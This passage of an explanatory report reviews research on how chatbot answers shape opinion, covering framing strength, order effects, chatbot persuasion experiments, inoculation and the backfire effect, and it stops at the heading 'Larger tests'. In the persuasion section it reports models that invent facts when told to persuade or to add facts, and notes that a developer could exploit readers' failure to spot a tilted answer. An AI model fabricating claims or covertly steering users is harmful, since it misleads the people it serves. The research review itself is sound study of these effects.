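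"Strong" here means that people find a frame persuasive, so an argument can be strong without being true or logically sound. Chong and Druckman warn that strong frames can rest on exaggeration or appeal to prejudice. Predicting persuasion from ratings of persuasiveness is somewhat circular, though the ratings came from different people and did not by themselves determine what would happen when two frames competed. Under this definition, nobody can tell whether two paragraphs are equally strong by reading them carefully, so a chatbot developer would have to test them on people.

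The model also depends on readers already having views about the considerations. Someone who has never thought about housing supply has no $v$ for it, and an AI answer may give them one. Cancellation is therefore a safer prediction for familiar issues than for obscure ones.

### Which side comes first

Even if two arguments are equally strong, one has to come first on the page. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, Miller and Campbell (1959) gave people the two sides of a lawsuit over damages. They varied the time between the two sides and the time between the second side and when people gave their opinion. The first side had an advantage when the second followed immediately and people gave their opinion a week later. The second side had an advantage when it came a week after the first and people gave their opinion immediately. In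 the other two combinations, order made little difference.

An answer without a verdict presents the opposing sides seconds apart. If the lawsuit result carries over, order should hardly matter to a user who decides on the spot, but a user who votes a week later may favour the side they read first. The effect of order may also depend on the reader. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, found that the first message had more influence on students who thought the issue would affect them personally, while the second had more influence on the others. Chatbot users choose their own questions, which makes them more like the students who expected to be affected.

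Chong and Druckman (2010) found in *Dynamic Public Opinion* that when days or weeks separated competing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who formed a firm opinion at the first message tended to stick to it. This is a reason to put both sides in one answer, since a user who asks in March for the case for a cap and in April for the case against it may mostly remember April's.

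None of the three chatbot experiments below varied which side came first, so the size of any order effect in AI answers is unknown. Even a small effect could matter, because a chatbot that always lists the case for a cap first would push all its users in the same direction, whereas newspapers and friends vary in which side they present first.

### Three experiments with chatbots

The most direct test of a balanced chatbot is a very small study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Each of 83 students talked with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5 about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. In each of five to ten rounds, the balanced chatbot gave one argument for the student's view and one against it. The opposing chatbot always disagreed with the student, and the reinforcing chatbot always agreed.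 The researchers classed each student's stance as for, against or unclear, and counted any move between these classes as a change of opinion.

| Chatbot | Students | Changed their opinion | Average trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) | 5.17 |

Three in ten students changed their opinion after talking to the balanced chatbot (first row), and a third did after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so roughly 30% of students might have given a different answer the second time even without talking to one.

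The results are harder to interpret because it is unclear when the opinion changes occurred. After using the chatbot, every student discussed the same topic with a research assistant, who disagreed with them from a script and then worked towards a consensus. In the methods section, Song and colleagues describe a change of opinion as one between the start and end of the chatbot conversation, but elsewhere they describe the changes as happening during the later discussion. If the second measurement came after that discussion, the research assistant may have caused many of the changes in all three groups.

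The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 53. It is significant by the usual standard (p is about 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this big would turn up about 3% of the time if the chatbots had the same effect). But the experiment involved three such comparisons, and a standard correction for that would raise p to about 0.10, so there is only weak evidence that direct disagreement changes more minds than a balanced chatbot. The paper is inconsistent about the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots, which its text reports as not significant and its summary table lists as significant. Repeating the test on the published counts gives a p of about 0.056, which supports the text.

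The trust result is firmer. Students trusted the balanced chatbot 0.93 points more than the opposing one ($d$ of about 1.3), and they also trusted the reinforcing chatbot more than the opposing one. The questionnaire may explain part of this, because it counted seeming objective, with "no hidden agenda", as a component of trust, and a chatbot that gives both sides will nearly always score well on that. The opposing chatbot was also at a disadvantage because it switched sides if a student came to agree with it, in order to keep disagreeing, and two students noticed this.

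In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an eye tracker to test whether a staged debate, which is livelier than a list of arguments, holds people's attention on the side they dislike. They recruited 40 people at a university and analysed data from 39. Each person explored four topics, such as universal basic income, in a debate between GPT-4 personas. They explored four others with a search engine that lists snippets from web articles for and against a proposal in two columns. The two-column page resembles an AI answer without a verdict, except that people wrote the arguments.

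People spent an average of 52% of their argument-reading time on the opposing side in the debate and 54% in the two columns. The average shift away from their initial beliefs was also similar, at 0.40 and 0.47. That score multiplies the number of steps someone moved on a five-step scale by their confidence, so one step at moderate confidence should count as 3. The median shift was zero with both systems. Neither difference in averages was significant, and both slightly favoured the columns.

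One reason may be that users of the debate could choose and edit the personas. They picked about one more persona who agreed with them than who disagreed. People who picked more opponents changed their beliefs more ($\rho$ = 0.38, a rank correlation), but this doesn't show that the opponents persuaded them, since people who are open to changing their minds may seek out opponents. The attention figures also make the debate look better than it was, because Shi and colleagues adjusted them for the number of personas on each side and excluded sessions in which someone had looked at only one side.

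The researchers conclude that the debate offered some protection to people who are especially prone to favour their own side. The evidence is thin (p = 0.085 for reading time and p = 0.15 for the number of times people's eyes rested on the text). In a preliminary check, the net change in support for the proposals differed between the two systems (p = 0.0015). Two formats can therefore move people from their starting views by the same small amount while shifting the group's average towards different answers.

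*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows this pull more clearly. In this University of Washington experiment, 299 Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions on obscure topics before and after talking with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of ChatGPT. The topics that liberals usually support were multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a conservation law. Those that conservatives usually support were covenant marriage, which is harder to leave than ordinary marriage, and unilateralism in foreign policy. The neutral version, GPT-3.5 without partisan instructions, declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political test, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one.

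On the liberal topics, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties towards support. People who talked to the conservative version ended up much less supportive than people who talked to the neutral one, with odds of a more conservative shift about four times as high. The liberal version had no detectable effect beyond that of the neutral version. The two versions are just as likely to have persuaded people by a similar amount as to have persuaded nobody, so assuming that the neutral version had no effect could lead a reader to miss the liberal version's effect. On the conservative topics, the neutral chatbot moved Republicans towards support and Democrats away from it.

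Fisher and colleagues suggest that these issues have several dimensions and that people had no party line to follow. A conservative might like the Lacey Act after learning that it carries criminal penalties. The conversations suggest another explanation. About 81% of first messages asked what the topic was, and a description of a conservation law naturally starts with the harm the law is meant to prevent. A reader with no prior view then learns the case for the law as part of its definition, and may never ask for the case against. The experiment can't confirm this, and it had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell how much opinions would have drifted anyway.

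The neutral chatbot often gave descriptions instead of arguments for each side, so the experiment only partly tests this format. It does show that a chatbot can change people's opinions without taking a position.

### Equal headings, unequal arguments

Many balanced answers put the arguments for and against under separate headings, with a few bullet points each. This layout makes the two sides look equal, but two experiments on AI persuasion suggest that the content of the arguments matters more, particularly how much specific information they contain.

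In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model was instructed to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Each model used one of eight strategies, chosen at random, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or giving as many facts and as much evidence as possible.

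Giving facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models that had only their developers' training.

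When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to give facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

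The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The full study covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something non-political, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

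The researchers then limited the AI to human reply length and speed. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had since been coached. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well ($R^2$ = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and better than the number of *accurate* claims did (0.75). Participants were also poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

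Neither study randomised the number of claims directly. The researchers randomised strategies or limits, which changed other things too. The limited AI was slower and briefer as well as less informative. When Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and the word count into the same model in 2026, claims predicted persuasion better, which is evidence against the idea that length alone explains it. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

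This emphasis on quantity doesn't necessarily conflict with Chong and Druckman's finding that a frame's strength matters more than how often it is repeated, because repeating one frame is different from adding a new claim. A list of ten different claims is more likely to contain one that a particular reader finds strong, which is one of three explanations the 2026 study leaves open. The others are that each claim adds a little, and that readers take a long list as a sign of a good case.

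Now take a chatbot that answers a question about a proposed rent cap in an invented city. Under "Arguments for", it gives six claims, all made up for this example:

- Rents have risen 31% in four years.
- Wages have risen 12% over the same period.
- Last year 4,200 households had a rent increase of more than 10%.
- The cap would limit increases to 5% a year.
- It would exempt new buildings for 20 years.
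- In a neighbouring city, a fifth fewer tenants moved out in the three years after a similar cap began.

Under "Arguments against", it gives two:

- Critics worry about the effect on housing supply.
- Some economists warn of unintended consequences.

An automated grader that checks for both sides would probably pass this answer. But the answer gives readers six points for defending the cap and only a vague worry for opposing it, which they could have come up with on their own.

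The two persuasion studies allow a rough prediction of the tilt, but it has to be inferred because both tested one-sided persuasion. The simplest assumption is that each side's claims persuade users as much as they would alone, so the net effect is the difference between the two sides. The case for the cap has four more claims than the case against it. At 0.30 points per claim, users would shift 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 points out of 100 in favour of the cap.

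The estimate is higher if ratios matter more than differences. Going from 2 claims to 6 would then have the same effect as going from 12 to 37, since both roughly triple the number. The limited AI lost 4.2 points, so the tilt would be about 4 points. This is probably too high, because it attributes the whole effect of the limits on length and speed to the number of claims.

On the 0-to-10 scale, the two estimates are about 0.1 and 0.4 points. With a standard deviation of 2.5, that is a $d$ of 0.05 to 0.16. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 610 readers for each version of the answer if the larger estimate is right, and more than 6,000 if the smaller one is. Song and colleagues had fewer than 30 students per chatbot, so their experiment could have missed a tilt this small.

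The true effect may be smaller. The claims in both studies came in conversations of about 9 to 14 minutes, and the 2025 study found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word written message. A reader who sees a heading for the other side may also stop to think of arguments that belong under it. But the effect could also be larger, since a weak frame sometimes pushed people towards the strong one in Chong and Druckman's experiments, and "unintended consequences" is a very weak argument.

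A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could keep the headings and total length the same, vary the number of specific claims on each side (six and six, six and two, two and six, two and two), and measure support for the cap before and after. If the inference is right, opinion should shift towards the side with more specific claims in both unequal versions. Comparing the two equal versions would show whether six strong claims on each side affect opinion differently from two.

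Readers don't always notice the imbalance. In a second task, Fisher and colleagues had people divide a city budget with a chatbot's help. The partisan and neutral versions used much the same persuasion techniques but emphasised different things, such as safety or fairness. Only 54% of people with a partisan chatbot said afterwards that it was biased, and those who noticed the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't. A developer could exploit this to favour one side, but the same tilt can arise by accident if a model's training data contain more detail about one side than the other.

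Telling the model to give both sides the same number of facts is a risky remedy. Instructing GPT-4o to supply more facts made it less accurate, so a model that has to find four more arguments against a cap may invent some. If one side has much less evidence, matching the numbers would also hide that from the reader. For a question like rent control, shortening the longer list may be safer. The chatbot could keep the two strongest claims for the cap and replace the two generalities against it with specific, checkable claims of similar strength. The user would then also have four claims to verify instead of twelve.

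## Inoculation against later arguments

A chatbot's answer about rent control may not change a user's opinion, but it may still change how they respond to arguments they hear later from neighbours, leaflets and advertisements before a vote. Psychologists call this delayed effect *inoculation*, by analogy with a vaccine, which exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight off the real one.

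### A warning and a weak dose

An inoculation message combines a *forewarning* that someone will try to change people's minds with a *refutation*, which presents a weakened form of the coming argument and explains what is wrong with it. A message about global warming might read, "Some groups will tell you that scientists disagree about the cause, and they may show you a petition. Anyone with a science degree could sign it, and very few of the signatories study the climate." Researchers also call inoculation *prebunking* when it is meant to protect people against false claims.

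The refutation can have exactly the same content as the tenants' refutational leaflet, but people in an inoculation experiment rate their support for a cap only after they have read the refutation and then encountered an attack on its conclusion.

A message can make people more resistant to later arguments without persuading them itself. Suppose average support for a cap is 6 out of 10 both before and after people read the leaflet. A landlords' advertisement then lowers support to 5.5 among those readers, and to 4.5 among similar people who never saw the leaflet. The leaflet reduced the advertisement's effect by one point.

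Debunking, unlike inoculation, corrects a claim that someone already believes. The meta-analysis *Debunking*, which covered 52 samples with 6,878 people, found large effects of corrections ($d$ = 1.14 to 1.33), but the false belief still largely persisted ($d$ = 0.75 to 1.06), especially when people had thought of their own reasons for it. This persistence is the main argument for inoculating people before they encounter a false claim. In practice the distinction is not clear, because most adults have already heard some of the other side's claims. Inoculation can still help people who have already encountered the misinformation, according to *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025).

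### The original experiments

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiments in 1961. They used *cultural truisms*, beliefs that nearly everyone in their society held and had never heard questioned, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal or have a chest X-ray every year. McGuire expected such beliefs to be easy to overturn because people had no practice in defending them and saw no need to.

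Students first received a defence of a truism. A *supportive* defence gave reasons why the truism was right, and a *refutational* defence rebutted arguments against it. Two days later the students read an attack, then rated the truism on a 15-point scale:

| What students read | Average belief (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| Neither defence nor attack | 12.6 |
| Attack only | 6.6 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 7.4 |
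| Refutational defence, then attack | 10.3 |

The attack alone lowered students' belief by 6 points. The supportive defence prevented about an eighth of that drop and the refutational defence about three-fifths, so hearing more reasons for something they already believed did little to prepare students for an attack.

Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether the refutational group had simply remembered the answers to the arguments in the attack. They compared attacks that used arguments students had seen rebutted with attacks that used new ones. The defence protected students almost as well against the new arguments. McGuire's explanation was that the defence shows people their belief is vulnerable, and this sense of threat motivates them to think of further defences.

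Truisms are unusual beliefs, though, because people rarely hear them disputed. Most people already know that rent control has opponents, so a chatbot that mentions them isn't revealing that a user's view is open to attack.

### How big the effect is and how fast it fades

In 2010, Banas and Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation on many topics besides truisms. Inoculated people resisted attacks better than people who had received no message ($d$ of about 0.43) or a supportive one (about 0.22). Protection again extended to new arguments as well as rebutted ones. But messages that created more threat did not produce significantly more resistance, which is a problem for McGuire's explanation.

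Recent experiments mostly concern false or manipulative news. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation made misinformation less credible ($d$ = −0.36) and accurate information somewhat more credible ($d$ = 0.20). It did not significantly change people's intention to share misinformation. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, which covers 40 studies and 85,373 people, found almost the same reduction in credibility (0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.48), but also found that people were less willing to share misinformation (a reduction of 0.23). On a credibility scale from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of 0.35 is about half a point.

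Those are mostly short-term results. Banas and Rains found that resistance held up over moderate delays and declined after about two weeks. Maertens and colleagues then measured the decline directly in five experiments with 11,759 people, using a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, an online game called Bad News, and short videos about emotional manipulation. Here are the effects in $d$, with positive numbers meaning more protection:

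| Format | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Short video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text is the closest of these to an AI answer, and it lost about 60% of its effect within a month. Reading it again after eight days seemed to help, though people who read it twice did not differ significantly from people who read it once. The evidence on video is less clear than the table suggests, because the video effects lost significance within two weeks, according to the paper's discussion.

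Some of the text's effect was ordinary persuasion. Maertens and colleagues asked people what share of experts agree that humans cause global warming, then showed them a petition suggesting that scientists disagree. The average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among people who hadn't read the text but rose from 85% to 92% among those who had, so the text did much more than offset the petition's effect.

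Remembering the intervention seems to matter more than feeling threatened. Across all five experiments, people who remembered more of it resisted better. After a booster video that reviewed how to spot emotional manipulation, the effect at 29 days was 0.44. After a booster that only reminded people of the danger, it was 0.26, hardly better than with no booster. If the same holds for chatbots, one answer will give little protection eight months later unless the user returns to the subject or the answer was unusually memorable.

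*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) tested 806 users with Instagram's quiz feature. Those who had seen the prebunking were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a news headline, and the effect lasted five months. But someone who had become suspicious of every headline would also do well on that question.

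### Better judgement or more doubt

*Signal detection theory* separates these two possibilities. In this theory, every headline feels true to some degree, and a reader calls it true if the feeling is stronger than some cut-off. To readers with good discernment, true headlines feel clearly truer than false ones. Readers who doubt everything have a high cut-off, so they reject more headlines of both kinds.

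Let $H$ be the share of true headlines that a reader calls true, and $F$ the share of false headlines that the reader calls true. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. Then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here $d'$ measures discernment (it is not the effect size $d$) and $c$ measures the tendency to answer "false". In the following invented example, a reader starts with no tendency either way and then takes one of two courses:

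| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After a course that adds only doubt | 58% | 20% | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| After a course that improves discernment | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

Both courses cut belief in false headlines from 30% to 20%, so they would look equally good in a study that showed people only false headlines.

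The added doubt leads to more mistakes when most of what people read is true. If 95 of every 100 headlines are true, the reader makes 30 mistakes per 100 before any course, 41 after the course that adds doubt, and 20 after the course that improves discernment. People may also be too sceptical to begin with. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants. They found that people already rate true news as much more accurate than false news ($d$ = 1.12), but are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true ($d$ = 0.32).

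When participants rate headlines on a scale, researchers can plot $H$ against $F$ for every possible cut-off and measure the area under the resulting *receiver operating characteristic* curve. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discernment.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this method to five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game called Go Viral!. They concluded that the games made players call more news false, both true and fake, without improving discernment. In one comparison, the area under the curve did not change significantly (0.75 to 0.78), while the measure of bias rose clearly. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports the same pattern in separate data and notes that players may only have changed how they used the rating scale.

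The games could still improve discernment by a worthwhile amount, since the reanalysis's confidence interval for that change in area runs from −0.02 to 0.34 in $d$. Some of the original experiments also included very few true items (3 out of 21 in two of them), which makes it hard to measure how people treat true news.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, answered with a much larger reanalysis of 33 experiments and 37,025 people. They found that games and videos improved discernment without making participants more sceptical in general. By contrast, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools individual data from 30 experiments and 30,530 people and finds that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to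 judge information false but did not improve discernment. Paying people for correct answers did improve it. However, the same analysis found both better discernment and more doubt three to four weeks after the interventions.

So two large syntheses that use the same theory contradict each other. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that the 33 experiments all come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them doesn't fix it. The group's best-known member is Sander van der Linden, whom Boston Review describes as the most influential modern proponent of inoculation theory. He is also an author of the booster and Instagram studies. Stafford leans towards thinking that inoculation works but leaves room for doubt.

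Stafford also counts *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) as independent evidence against inoculation. Its experiments, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. They show that well-meant interventions can spread doubt, but they are weaker evidence about inoculation itself.

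The two sides broadly agree that inoculation makes false claims less credible, but they disagree about how it affects the credibility of true ones. Until independent groups find the same gain in discernment with realistic headlines, it's reasonable to regard it as plausible rather than established.

Much of the disputed evidence concerns games and videos that teach people to recognise manipulation in general. An AI answer usually rebuts a particular claim, so a study about particular claims may be a better guide. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation that stressed accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11). It had little effect on how they judged true statements, so there was little sign that it made them more doubtful in general.

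### AI-written prebunking before an election

The largest test with AI took place around the 2024 US presidential election. For *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before election day and 4,385 of them again about a week afterwards. GPT-4o wrote the prebunking material, which voters either read as articles or received in a scripted chatbot conversation. It rebutted rumours about non-citizens voting or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. A control group got material on neutral topics, such as making a plan to vote.

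Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims and rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10. Agreement started at about 4.7 on average (roughly 2.5 among Democrats and 7.0 among Republicans). Prebunking lowered agreement by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 points about a week after the first survey.

After people read the articles, agreement rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 in the prebunking group. On these figures, about three-fifths of the 0.32-point effect came from resisting the articles, and the rest came from correcting what people had believed at the start. This differs from McGuire's work with truisms, where nobody's initial beliefs needed correcting.

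Prebunking also lowered belief in the rumours on the other topic, which it hadn't mentioned, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance. It could also be ordinary persuasion, because participants had not read articles promoting those rumours immediately beforehand and so had no new arguments to resist. And since all the rumours were false, agreement with them doesn't show whether participants would also have doubted a true report of an election error. Participants didn't become more cynical about elections. Their trust in the national count rose by 0.16 points, though this gain was no longer detectable after the election, when Republicans' trust jumped because their candidate had won.

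The paper reports that articles, which are cheaper, reduced belief in rumours about as well as the chatbot did. But the experiment was too small to detect a moderate advantage for either format, though it could have detected a huge one. Only 624 people were in the article groups, compared with 4,808 in the chatbot groups. Scaling the published standard error to those numbers gives a margin of roughly plus or minus 0.33 points on the difference between the formats, which is about as large as the whole effect of prebunking.

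### A warning without a rebuttal

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a forewarning on its own in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a short notice that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The chatbot then tried to change participants' views, nearly always by arguing against their initial position. The participants were 1,992 Americans who discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 and another 1,216 who each discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5.

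The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which position the chatbot would argue for worked no better than the general notice. The warning came without a rebuttal, so the result suggests that a warning alone can substantially reduce attitude change, at least when the attack follows within minutes. This doesn't conflict with the video experiment, where the threat booster didn't help but had to work about three weeks later.

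Here, too, it is unclear whether people became more discerning. Trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly (−0.8 points out of 100, interval −2.4 to 0.7), so the warning hadn't simply made people distrust AI. But the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, and participants may have discounted good and bad arguments alike. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether the warning would reduce the influence of an accurate chatbot. To find out, researchers could give the warning to people who then talk to either an accurate chatbot or a misleading one. If the warning improves discernment, it should reduce the misleading chatbot's influence much more than the accurate one's.

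### Protecting a false belief

Inoculation can work even when the protected belief is false. One of McGuire's truisms was that everybody should have a yearly chest X-ray, which doctors no longer advise. A skilful defence of that advice in 1961 would have helped people resist the arguments that later changed it.

A chatbot might wrongly tell a user that the sun is causing present global warming and add, "You may hear that scientists have ruled out the sun, but satellites have only measured its brightness since the 1970s." The remark about satellites is true and seems to answer the objection. A week later, the user reads a much stronger version of the objection, based on the cooling of the upper atmosphere. If protection extends to new arguments, as it did in the early experiments, the user will tend to resist this one too, even though the chatbot never answered it.

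An answer with a rebuttal should therefore protect whatever conclusion it favours. If it worked as well as the climate text, the effect would be about 0.7 at first and 0.3 after a month, whether the conclusion was true or false. These numbers are a guess, because the modern experiments described here tried to protect people from falsehoods, and a false conclusion may be harder to defend once people meet good evidence against it. On rent control, where the facts don't settle the matter, the same protection would make users less responsive to new evidence about rents or building, whichever side the chatbot took.

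Stating the strongest form of an objection is a partial safeguard. If the rebuttal still holds, the user has a good reason to resist later versions, and if it doesn't, the user has at least seen the argument that should change their mind. Researchers could test which kind of resistance an answer produces by showing its readers both sound and unsound arguments a week later and calculating $d'$ and $c$ for arguments instead of headlines. An informative answer would raise $d'$, while one that merely entrenched its conclusion would raise only $c$.

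An answer without a verdict contains no warning and no rebuttal, so inoculation theory predicts little protection against later arguments. For a supporter of rent control, the paragraph in favour is like a supportive defence, which hardly helped McGuire's students, and the paragraph against is an attack with no rebuttal. Users may think of their own rebuttals, but people who don't know much about housing probably won't.

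One exception is that the paragraphs may answer each other without saying so. If an answer includes opponents' warning that landlords will build less and supporters' point that the rent cap exempts new buildings for 20 years, readers who support the cap leave with a reply to the warning. Another point might give readers who oppose the cap a reply to supporters. Both groups would then be harder to persuade later, while the average opinion stayed the same.

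The other exception is the lopsided answer, which gives six specific claims for a rent cap and only "unintended consequences" against it. That objection is a weak dose of the opposing case, vague enough for readers to dismiss without help. When they later see specific evidence that landlords have taken flats off the market, they may think they have already considered that side.

Researchers could test this by giving people either the lopsided answer or one with equally specific claims on both sides, then showing everyone the same strong case against the cap a month later. They would need about 200 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28, the size of the climate text's remaining effect after 29 days. If the vague objection works as an inoculation, the later case should move readers of the lopsided answer less.

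## The backfire effect

The *backfire effect* occurs when someone becomes surer of a belief after reading evidence against it. Early studies reported it, but later and much larger experiments have mostly failed to find it. If it does occur, a chatbot's answer that includes a view the user dislikes might strengthen the user's existing belief. For example, someone who thinks the sun is causing global warming might become more convinced after reading the evidence against this. People have often cited the effect as a reason not to correct false beliefs at all.

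### What counts as backfire

Backfire means that a person holds a belief more strongly *because of* evidence against it. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, define this by comparing the same person in two situations. In a simplified version of their notation:

$$\tau_i = Y_i(\text{evidence}) - Y_i(\text{no evidence})$$

Here $Y_i(\text{evidence})$ is how strongly person $i$ would hold the belief after reading evidence against it, and $Y_i(\text{no evidence})$ is how strongly they would hold it at the same moment if they hadn't read it. A positive $\tau_i$ means the evidence backfired. Researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same person, so they randomly decide who reads the evidence and compare the two groups' average belief strength.

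Suppose a user rates their belief that the sun is to blame at 7 out of 10, and would give the same rating tomorrow if nothing happened. A chatbot then presents evidence against it. If the user now says 8, the evidence has backfired. If they say 7, they have failed to update but are no more wrong than before. If they say 6 and complain that the chatbot is biased, the evidence reduced their belief, though the chatbot may have lost some of their trust.

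Two groups' beliefs can also move further apart without a backfire effect. If belief in a false claim drops from 7 to 6.8 among believers and from 3 to 1 among doubters, the gap grows from 4 points to 5.8, even though both groups have moved towards the truth. This can happen when people judge evidence more favourably if it agrees with their existing views (biased assimilation).

Distrust is harder to separate from backfire. A user who thinks a source is worthless should ignore it and stay at 7, but a user who thinks the source *lies* may treat its denials as evidence. Say someone gives a rumour a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a news outlet would deny it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. After the outlet denies it, Bayes' rule gives

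$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67$$

The denial raised the person's belief from 50% to 67%. This meets the definition of backfire above, although the person's reasoning is valid and only their assumption about the outlet may be wrong.

### Two experiments out of five

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) made the idea famous with *When Corrections Fail*. In autumn 2005 they had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, chosen at random, the article then described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. All the students then rated their agreement with the claim that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

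The following spring, 197 students read similar articles on other claims, including the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. The correction pointed out that revenue fell sharply after the first cuts and still hadn't recovered by 2004. Here is the share of students who agreed with each false or unsupported claim:

| Claim | Conservatives, no correction | Conservatives, correction | Others, no correction | Others, correction |
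|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi weapons (2005) | 32% | 64% | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts (2006) | 36% | 67% | 31% | 28% |

Nyhan and Reifler's explanation is that people argue against unwelcome information in their heads, and if they argue hard enough, they end up with more reasons for their view than they started with. They doubted that distrust of the media explained the result, since students who distrusted the article should simply have ignored the correction. Whether the article was attributed to the *New York Times* or Fox News also made no significant difference in the 2006 experiments, though a name at the top of the page may have been too subtle to matter.

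The other three experiments did not show the effect. In 2006, a simpler version of the Iraq article made conservatives *less* likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research made no significant difference to liberals, whom Nyhan and Reifler expected to resist it, but reduced belief in the claim among everyone else. An experiment on a claim from a Michael Moore film produced no significant results.

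The two positive results also came from small groups. The 2005 experiment had only 33 conservatives, so the 95% confidence interval for the 32-point rise runs from about 0 to 65 points. The tax experiment had 60 conservatives, and its interval runs from roughly 7 to 55 points.

The wording of the Iraq question may also have contributed. It included the suggestion that Saddam Hussein had hidden the weapons, which gave people who still trusted Bush a way to reconcile that trust with having just read that Iraq had no stockpiles. Nyhan and Reifler used a simpler question in 2006 and mention this as one possible reason the effect disappeared.

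### Larger tests

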